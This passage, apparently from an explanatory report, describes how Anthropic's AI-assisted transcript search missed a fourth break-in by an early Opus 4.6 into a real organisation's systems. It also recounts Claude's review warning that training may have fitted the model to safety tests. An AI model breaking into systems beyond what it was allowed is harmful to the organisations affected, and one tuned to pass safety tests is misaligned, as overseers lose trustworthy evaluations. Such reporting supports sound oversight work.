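Anthropic also relied on AI for the transcript search that found the three break-ins during its cyber tests. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The omission was probably an ordinary mistake and not concealment by the AI. But when Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low in February, it didn't know that an early version of the model had already broken into a real organisation's systems.

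Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence on AI, but only if they get access. The trust that can request an external review of Anthropic's August report had not requested one, according to thezvi. The report did include a review by Claude, which raised the concern that training might have fitted the model to the safety tests. Anthropic found the missing transcripts, and with them the fourth break-in, while gathering material to share with METR.
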